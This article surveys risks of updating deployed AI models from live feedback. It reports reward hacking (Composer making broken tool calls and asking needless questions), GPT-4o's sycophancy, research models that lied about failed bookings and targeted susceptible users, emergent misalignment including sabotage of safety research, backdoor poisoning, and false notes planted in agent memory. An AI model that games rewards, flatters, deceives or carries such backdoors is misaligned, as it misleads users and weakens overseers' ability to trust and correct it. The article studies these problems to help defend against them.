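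Errors do fairly little harm if the agent works on a separate copy of the code and a person reviews the result before anyone relies on it. Even then, an early mistake can spoil hours of later work. An agent that can reach other systems may do damage before review, as when OpenAI's model entered a public contest against its instructions. Dzhulgakov noted that a failed attempt in simulation wastes only computing time, whereas each live update is in effect an experiment on users.

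A long-running agent differs from an advertising model most in its range of outputs. The agent can write almost any program and run almost any command its permissions allow, but the reward measures only a few aspects of the result. Composer has already learned ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. An update can also raise the reward while changing some other behaviour that nobody measured.

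Jackson and colleagues hope to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would suit the developer whose team has its own date module. But a single team supplies far less data than all of Cursor's customers. A team generating 100 million tokens a day would take ten days to supply one billion, and the current loop uses several billion for each update. A team would probably need either a method that learns from much less data or updates that are weeks apart.

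Cursor is giving its agents longer tasks. It trained a later model, Grok 4.7, with more weight on problems that take many hours, and *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* describes a workspace in which a coordinating agent can hand out tasks to thousands of other agents over months. Cursor could keep the feedback quick by asking users to judge the work at intermediate points, but each request takes up users' time, which the agent is supposed to save.

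## Misleading and malicious feedback

A model can learn the wrong thing even when every part of a live update loop works as designed. The reward only approximates what the developer wants, so training can teach the model to earn a high score in a way the developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model can split a program into needlessly small functions because the scoring software treats small functions as simpler code.

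### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer, the coding agent that Cursor updated about every five hours. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Composer sometimes wrote calls that the software couldn't carry out, and Cursor's engineers at first discarded these examples before training. A broken call therefore earned no reward, while a genuine attempt at a task that Composer would probably fail usually earned a negative one, so Composer began to make broken calls on hard tasks.

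This can happen even though no update rewards a broken call. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and genuine attempts at some kind of task succeed 20% of the time. The average reward for trying is then −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so other actions, including broken calls, become more likely. Tab, Cursor's other model, also has an action that scores zero, showing no suggestion. Cursor included that option on purpose, but broken calls scored zero in Composer because of how the engineers had cleaned the data. They fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

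In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could bring a penalty but a clarifying question could not. Composer started asking questions instead of editing. A question is sometimes the right response, because the request is vague, but a sound reward would eventually make an edit more attractive than another question. Because of a quirk in Cursor's formula, this never happened. The engineers noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward function, and the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula or say how they discovered the broken calls.

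### Whether users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more flaws to exploit, because every step between a user's action and the reward can contain one. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they object, and each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw to fix.

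They add that this depends on a reward that captures what users want, and both of Composer's hacks arose because the reward did not. Some users were presumably annoyed to get a question instead of an edit, but the reward kept favouring questions until an engineer looked at the rate of edits.

The claim is most convincing for faults that users notice quickly and dislike. A programmer sees at once that her program doesn't run, but she may not find a security hole for a year, and she may enjoy hearing that her design is better than it is. Cursor counts a fall in messages from dissatisfied users as an improvement, but the number would also fall if the model became better at hiding its mistakes.

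### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

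OpenAI trained each GPT-4o update separately rather than having the model learn online, and had released five major updates since May 2024. But this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

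A small change in the mix of rewards can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. At 25% the two are level, and at 30% the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The standard test sets gave generally good results, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

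The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT gives the model, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to offer some versions to volunteers first.

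These details come from OpenAI's own accounts, which leave out how much each change contributed. They are still strong evidence against the idea that users will expose bad rewards, because users in the trial preferred the faulty version. The repair was fairly easy because OpenAI knew which update had caused the problem and still had the previous version. A system that changed every five hours would have gone through about 19 versions in the four days from the first release to the rollback. If the flattery had grown a little with each version, engineers would have had no obvious one to restore.

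### Two users in a hundred

Researchers had seen a more extreme form of this problem a few months earlier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a small-scale simulation of live updating in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In each round, the current version talked to these users, and the researchers trained the next version on their ratings of its answers.

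The model started out with ordinary safety training and behaved well in nearly all the conversations, but within a few rounds it had learned to please users by harmful means. As a booking assistant, it told the user that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error the user couldn't see. As a therapist, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal. In political conversations, it strongly agreed with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

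Those results assumed that every user rewards bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to reward it. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Both groups gave it good ratings, so this behaviour earned the highest reward.

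Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If it occurs in 2% of conversations, a tester who reads 60 random ones has about a 30% chance of seeing none of it. A standard test is even less likely to find it if the questions never contain the details that trigger it. Williams and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often did not rise after training, and did not change at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

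The researchers also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. This behaviour was less obviously harmful and earned the same approval.

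When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might therefore find a kind motive behind a harmful answer. Williams and colleagues caution, however, that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers describe one of the four settings as unrealistic, the one in which users who followed harmful advice had a good experience. Larger models of the period, with up to 27 billion weights, showed the same pattern. The GPT-4o episode later confirmed the milder part of the finding, that rewarding approval can make a real product too eager to please. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people, but it did see cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the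 sycophancy worse.

### When a model changes what it learns from

A model in use can also change the people it learns from. If a coding assistant keeps suggesting the standard library, programmers may start using that library by habit, and the next batch of data will show that they prefer it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a mathematical account of this feedback loop. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with weights θ. The model's performative risk is its average penalty on those data:

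$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Here Z is a single case and ℓ is the penalty for the model's prediction in that case. The weights appear twice because they determine both the prediction and the data. Ordinary retraining ignores the second effect. It collects data from the current version, θ<sub>t</sub>, and looks for the weights that would do best on them:

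$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

If this step returns the weights it started with, the model is performatively stable. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges borrowers more interest when its model predicts a higher risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 6% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and that every percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the real risk. The bank starts with a prediction of 6% and retrains the model after each round of loans.

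| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Eventually | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The final model is stable, and its prediction matches the default rate. It would pass a test on recent data, even though its predictions caused four of every ten defaults. If the penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), the stable model's average penalty is 0.09. A model that predicted no risk would average 0.06, the lowest possible here, because only 6% of the group would then default. Retraining moves away from that better result because each round treats the latest default rate as fixed.

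Minimizing performative risk directly has its own danger. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model predicts a biased coin, and its prediction pulls the coin in the same direction. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without any influence, and the pull is a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable model correctly predicts 75%. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but the model's average penalty is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A model that predicts people can likewise lower its penalty by making them more predictable.

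Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the weights, γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty, and β limits how sharply its slope can change. In the bank example ε is 0.4 and the limit is 1. When people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. Imagine a traffic model that predicts a jam on a bridge. Drivers avoid the bridge, so it stays clear, and the retrained model predicts clear roads, which brings the drivers back. Each new version is wrong, and a permanent forecast of 50% would do better.

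Stability is therefore a weak assurance. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from the optimal one, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that in general neither property implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two are close together under some conditions, but these include a bowl-shaped penalty with one lowest point, which large neural networks don't have. The proof also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when people use it, but users who have become used to flattery may react differently to the old, blunter model than they did before.

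Cursor's short update cycle doesn't remove the problem. The policy gradient, the formula behind the updates, treats the mix of situations users bring to the model as fixed. Fresh data show how programmers respond to the current version, but not how the next version will change their habits.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Composer's two hacks concerned only coding tasks, but a narrow bad lesson might also change how a model behaves in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave alarming answers to harmless questions on other subjects, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave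 such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

The broader misalignment did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. This makes live feedback harder to judge, because a record of code and its rating may not show why the user wanted it.

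Testers can easily miss the change. Misaligned answers became more frequent when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the training examples, and some models misbehaved only when the message contained a certain trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem so that it appears only with such triggers. Filtering the data may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce lists of numbers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining lists could still make it misaligned. A company that trains on text from its own earlier model could pass on a fault in this way even if none of the text is objectionable.

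Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately, and most follow-up work also used artificial data. An Anthropic study published in November 2025 came closer to ordinary training. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, in which the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging safety research or pretending to share their developers' aims.

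The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, resembles the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used four openly available models, two of which never learned to cheat from the documents. In the runs they list where a model did learn to cheat this way, average misalignment across their tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague to gain influence. A small model did so 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another with the same set-up. The researchers also picked most of the checkpoints by hand, just after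 cheating had peaked, so the figures don't show what a typical training run would produce.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems whose faulty tests failed correct programs and passed ones that cheated. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but inoculation prompting kept it close to the level of models that never cheated. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

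They then tried to protect the model in advance, as a developer would want to do before letting it learn in use. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their scale of misalignment, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 scored by models not trained on the documents. So a model can answer as intended before release and still react badly to later training.

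The result also depends on what the testers measure. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers by the main measure. The researchers suspected subtler effects, so they tested the model for deception and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour. A pattern inside the network that they associate with toxic characters also became more active, and they suggest that this increase could serve as an early warning.

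Bad lessons can therefore spread, but they don't always, and whether they do depends on the model and the training method. None of these experiments used feedback from a live product. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they tested Composer for wider changes after its hacks, so nobody outside Cursor can tell if there were any. Inoculation prompting would also be awkward in a live product, because an instruction that permits cheating can make a model learn to cheat faster, and the cheating would happen in customers' work.

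### Tay and the 250 documents

Some users give bad feedback on purpose. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversation, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft had tested Tay with many kinds of users, but said it had not foreseen a coordinated attack on a particular weakness. Tay, often cited as a warning about online learning, is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the worst posts only repeated words that users had told it to repeat, and Microsoft never explained in detail how much the system had learned.

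A model is much harder to corrupt in an afternoon if the company collects ratings, filters them and tests each new version. But an attacker may want a less visible effect than a chatbot that insults everyone. Williams and colleagues point out that users could give feedback that trains a model to behave harmfully only with people whose profiles match theirs. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a "backdoor", and they call planting harmful training data "poisoning".

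In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much poisoned text a backdoor requires. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

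The study tested a harmless behaviour, and its largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. It also tested training before release rather than live updates. If the finding also holds for harmful behaviour, larger models and live updates, the extra data from a product's growth won't protect it by diluting bad examples.

Limiting the number of ratings per account should work well against attempts to shift a model's ordinary behaviour, but less well against backdoors. Suppose an update uses a million ratings, and an attacker with 100 accounts supplies 1,000 from each, or 10% of the total. A limit of ten ratings per account would reduce the attacker's share to about 0.1%, if few other users exceed the limit. On ordinary behaviour, everyone else's ratings would compete with the attacker's. But honest users never type a backdoor's trigger, so they would supply no ratings to outweigh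 the attacker's remaining 1,000. A developer therefore also has to look for small groups of examples that teach the same unusual response, and keep the newest data out of training long enough to check it.

### False notes in an agent's memory

If an agent keeps notes, an attacker can influence it without changing its weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how an agent might save part of a hostile document it reads during a routine web search, and how that note might affect an unrelated task weeks later. Nothing unusual happens in either session, so a monitor that examines one session at a time may miss the attack. Chu calls this a production incident but doesn't name the company or product.

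In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send an agent ordinary queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time. This figure counts false entries that got into memory, which do harm only if the agent later retrieves them and acts on them.

Chu reviewed 116 papers and sorted them by which part of the agent is attacked and how long the attack takes to work. No benchmark it covered tested attacks that build up over several sessions. Of the 28 combinations of target and timescale, seven had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of those seven. One person did the sorting, and the review mostly leaves out companies' unpublished defences, so the exact counts are uncertain.

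The survey also argues that a defence at one point in an agent cannot detect an attack at another. A filter on users' messages, for example, won't catch a false note that arrives through a web page. A sensible design would record where each note came from, stop outside text from being saved as an instruction, and ask a person before an old note leads to a payment or a deletion.

If the agent follows a false note and the company trains a new version on those sessions, deleting the note may not be enough, because the false lesson may also be in the weights. The company would then need a record of which notes influenced which training examples to know how far to roll back the model.

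## Forgetting old skills and safety training

An update can do damage even when every rating is honest and the lesson is correct. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that improves one answer can spoil another that nobody is checking. This causes catastrophic forgetting.

### Two lessons and two weights

A training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient of the loss, the penalty for wrong outputs. If g<sub>old</sub> and g<sub>new</sub> are the gradients on old and new data, and η sets the size of the step, then a step on new data changes the old loss by roughly

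$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}})$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, the new lesson also helps with the old task. If it is negative, the two lessons pull the weights in opposite directions, and the model gets worse at the old task as it learns the new one.

A hypothetical coding assistant has only two weights. For each request it computes a score, w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, where x<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the task involves dates and x<sub>2</sub> is 1 if the user belongs to the team with its own date module. The assistant uses the team's module if the score is positive and the standard library if it is negative. It has already learned to use the standard library for users outside the team, whose target score is −1. Its weights are −0.8 and 0, so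 a date task from one of these users scores −0.8, which is close to the target.

Now the trainer adds a request from a team member, with a target of +1. The loss is half the squared error. The assistant's score is again −0.8, an error of −1.8, so the new gradient is (−1.8, −1.8). The old gradient is (0.2, 0), and the dot product of the two is −0.36. With η at 0.1, the formula predicts that the old loss will rise by 0.036. The step moves the weights to −0.62 and 0.18, and the old loss rises by 0.052, from 0.020 to 0.072. The formula underestimates the rise because it leaves out the curvature of the loss. Curvature matters most for skills the model has mastered, where the old gradient is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no damage.

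If the trainer continues with team requests alone, the weights settle at 0.1 and 0.9. Team members then get a score of 1, as intended, but outsiders get 0.1, so the assistant uses the team's module for everyone. Weights of −1 and 2 would have given both groups the correct score. The network could therefore have learned both behaviours, but nothing in the new data moved the weights towards those values.

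### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight example, training on both kinds of request leads to weights of −1 and 2. But the developer has to keep the old data, and Chen and colleagues point out that this raises privacy concerns.

A developer without the old data can instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017:

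$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub>* is the value of weight i after the old task, F<sub>i</sub> estimates how strongly the old outputs depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, an outsider's score depends on w<sub>1</sub> but not on w<sub>2</sub>, so the penalty protects only w<sub>1</sub>. Training leaves w<sub>1</sub> at −0.8 and raises w<sub>2</sub> to 1.8, so the model learns the new task without changing outsiders' scores. In large networks, old and new tasks usually depend on some of the same weights.

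Low-rank adaptation leaves the old weights unchanged and trains a separate set of added weights for each new task. But the system has to choose the right set for each request, and what it learns on one task helps less with the others. The remaining option is to let the old weights change but penalise changes in the model's outputs, which keeps its behaviour close to what it was before.

Chen and colleagues give rough ratings of how demanding replay, weight penalties and added parts are. The last row of the table follows from how the method works.

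| Remedy | Storage | Extra work in training | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying old data | High | Medium | None |
| Protecting important weights | Low | Medium | None |
| Training separate parts | Medium, and grows with each task | Low | Slight delay |
| Staying close to the old policy | A copy of the old model | Running the old model as well | None |

The "low" rating for protecting weights is relative. Elastic weight consolidation stores an old value and an importance score for every weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs two trillion extra numbers.

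### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates answers that someone else wrote. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. Because results depend on the training settings, they ran each method dozens of times with different settings.

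When reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning did equally well on the new task, fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on unrelated tests, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with sharp drops in those unrelated scores.

The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They measured the change by the KL divergence between the original model π<sub>0</sub> and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

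$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This is zero when both models give every answer y the same probability, and it grows as they diverge.

Suppose a request has two correct answers. The original model gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong ones and keep the ratio between A and B, which gives about 86% A and 14% B. If all the examples for supervised fine-tuning use B, the model moves towards giving B every time. Both models are then always right, but the fine-tuned one is much further from the original. With the roles of the two models swapped in the formula to make the sum easier, the divergence is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying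 assumptions, that reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct policy closest to the original model.

The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image network, so a limit on weight changes would be a poor safeguard against forgetting.

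Reinforcement learning protects old skills only through this closeness. When the researchers trained the image network on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original answers, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A version of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers also preserved old skills about as well as the usual kind, which counts against another group's suggestion that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also learns from wrong answers.

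The result is useful because a developer can measure the divergence without any old data. It also favours Cursor's method, which trains Composer on the current version's own actions. Shenfeld and colleagues can't yet explain why a large divergence on one task harms performance on others, and they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. They tested whether the model kept its old skills in general knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming, but didn't test whether it still refused dangerous requests.

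### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a developer may have only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on its own answers in that case. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question together with an expert's answer, while the student gets only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. Cursor uses the same idea when it inserts a hint where Composer made a mistake.

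The method works because a model that has seen a good example can often answer well in its own style. On a test of using software tools, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the tasks by itself and all of them when shown the expert's answer. The answers it gave after seeing the expert's were still about twice as close to the original model's as those of a model fine-tuned on the expert answers.

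The researchers taught one model three skills in turn: using tools, answering chemistry questions and medical reasoning. The model kept all three with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill once training moved on to the next. They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions completely correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. For questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, the figures were 98% and 80%.

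The original model scored 91% on the direct questions when the researchers put the right article in its context. For facts like these, a memory system that always finds the right note works as well as changing the weights, and it can't cause forgetting.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. With a model of three billion weights it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, because the model was too poor at learning from the example in its context. It did better by four percentage points with seven billion weights and by seven points with 14 billion, so larger models may benefit more. But Shenfeld and colleagues report that some forgetting remains, and they haven't extended the method to flawed examples or users' conversations, which are most of what a product in use can supply. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking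 Models* (2026) describes a related method that would suit a coding assistant better, because the teacher receives feedback such as an error message instead of an expert's answer.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own lessons

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have gone further and let a model write its own training data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call their system SEAL. To learn a passage of text, it goes through these steps:

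1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, which the researchers call a self-edit.
2. A short round of fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights on those statements.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write self-edits of that kind.

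The model learns to write useful notes for itself. After this training, its accuracy on questions about new passages rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Its notes worked better than those written by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model.

In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights solved visual puzzles from a few examples. Each self-edit specified how to vary the examples, such as by rotating them, and which training settings to use. Before the model had practised writing self-edits, they led to a correct solution 20% of the time (8 of 40 attempts). After practice, they did so 72.5% of the time (29 of 40). The final test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the researchers had chosen puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve.

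Evaluating a self-edit is slow because the system has to fine-tune a model and then test it. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, a secondary summary, puts the time at 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit. At that rate, evaluating 1,000 self-edits one after another would take about 8.3 to 12.5 hours.

According to MIT News, SEAL also gets slowly worse at earlier tasks as it adapts to new information. This is unsurprising, since the reward depends only on the new passage and doesn't penalize an edit for erasing an earlier one. *STABLE* (2025) adds an update gate that checks each edit for forgetting and rejects it or scales it down if necessary. Zweiger told MIT News that fully deployed models of this kind were "still far off". In VentureBeat, Pari advised companies to be selective about what they put into the weights permanently. Facts that change can stay in external memory, and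 by that rule the lesson about the team's date module belongs in a note.

### How refusals wear away

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo that behavior, just as it can undo any other skill. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on as few as ten harmful examples could break its safety training, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened it too. The models they tested are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness.

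Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, investigated which harmless examples do the damage. They gave each model 520 harmful requests and had another model judge whether the answers were unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is the attack success rate. They also used a score called VISAGE, which measures how much disturbance a model's safety training can survive:

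$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-a,a)}\big[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\big]$$

To compute the score, the testers shift the model's weights by a random amount α, up to a limit a, and measure the attack success rate S(α) on the altered model. S<sub>max</sub> is 100%, and the average covers 100 random directions but excludes altered models on which every attack succeeds. A model scores high if its altered versions still refuse most harmful requests.

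Earlier work by Peng and colleagues found that a model's safety stays about the same while its weights move within a certain region, which they call the safety basin, and collapses at the edge. A model near the edge can therefore pass an ordinary safety test and fail after one more update. VISAGE also tests altered versions of the model, but putting 520 requests to one version in each of 100 directions of weight change takes 52,000 answers, which is a lot of work for a company that updates its model every five hours.

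Bach and colleagues started with 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. For each example, they calculated the size of its gradient, which shows how strongly training on it would change the model. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two models on sets of 3,000 examples, chosen in three different ways.

| Training examples | Share of VISAGE kept, Qwen-2.5-7B | Share kept, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
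|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100% | 100% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 62.2% | 72.2% | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 72.6% | 78.0% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middling gradients | 83.4% | 87.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were harmless and ordinary. Most were tasks with very short answers, such as sorting items into categories. Answers in this group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the group with middling gradients. The original models tend to write long answers, so training them to give short ones requires a large change. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples push a model back towards its state before safety training. Their measurements fit this, since models trained on these examples answered more like the version that had only been pre-trained. The short answers themselves may also contribute, because a model that learns to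 reply in a few words may stop explaining why it won't help. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

The researchers then tested a longer series of updates, training each of three models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. Their method keeps the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the middle. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages.

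| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for changed outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate parts that avoid overlap | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Middling gradients only | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

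Selecting examples gave the lowest average for all three models, but it only slowed the damage. LLaMA still answered 18.3% of harmful requests, up from 3.2% before any of this training. The order of the tasks also mattered, since the same method kept LLaMA's rate at about 1% in two other orders. Every method in the table trained only small added sets of weights and left the original ones frozen, so low-rank adaptation alone does not protect a model while the added weights are switched on.

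The method also helped the models keep ordinary skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3 scored 76.6% in mathematics after training on it, 44.1% after training on the medical questions and 40.4% at the end. With selected examples, it scored only 69.9% after the mathematics training but still scored 61.8% at the end. Training with selected examples took 50% longer. A developer who cares most about safety can choose the examples with the smallest gradients, which lowered the attack success rate further, to between 3.0% and 13.3%, but also lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

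The penalty for changed outputs barely reduced the attacks. This is surprising because *RL's Razor* found that models whose outputs changed little also forgot little. The penalty may have been too weak. Another possible explanation is that a model can answer mathematics questions almost as it did before but respond quite differently to a request for help with a crime. Until someone tests the connection directly, finding only a small change in outputs on the new task can't replace checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

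### The network that can no longer learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained on a long series of tasks learned new ones less and less well, until they did no better than a very simple network.

One cause is that some units stop learning. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training leaves a unit with negative input for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, so its weights stop changing. Sutton gave Sequoia Capital a more general explanation, which is that training gradually uses up the variety in a network's random starting weights.

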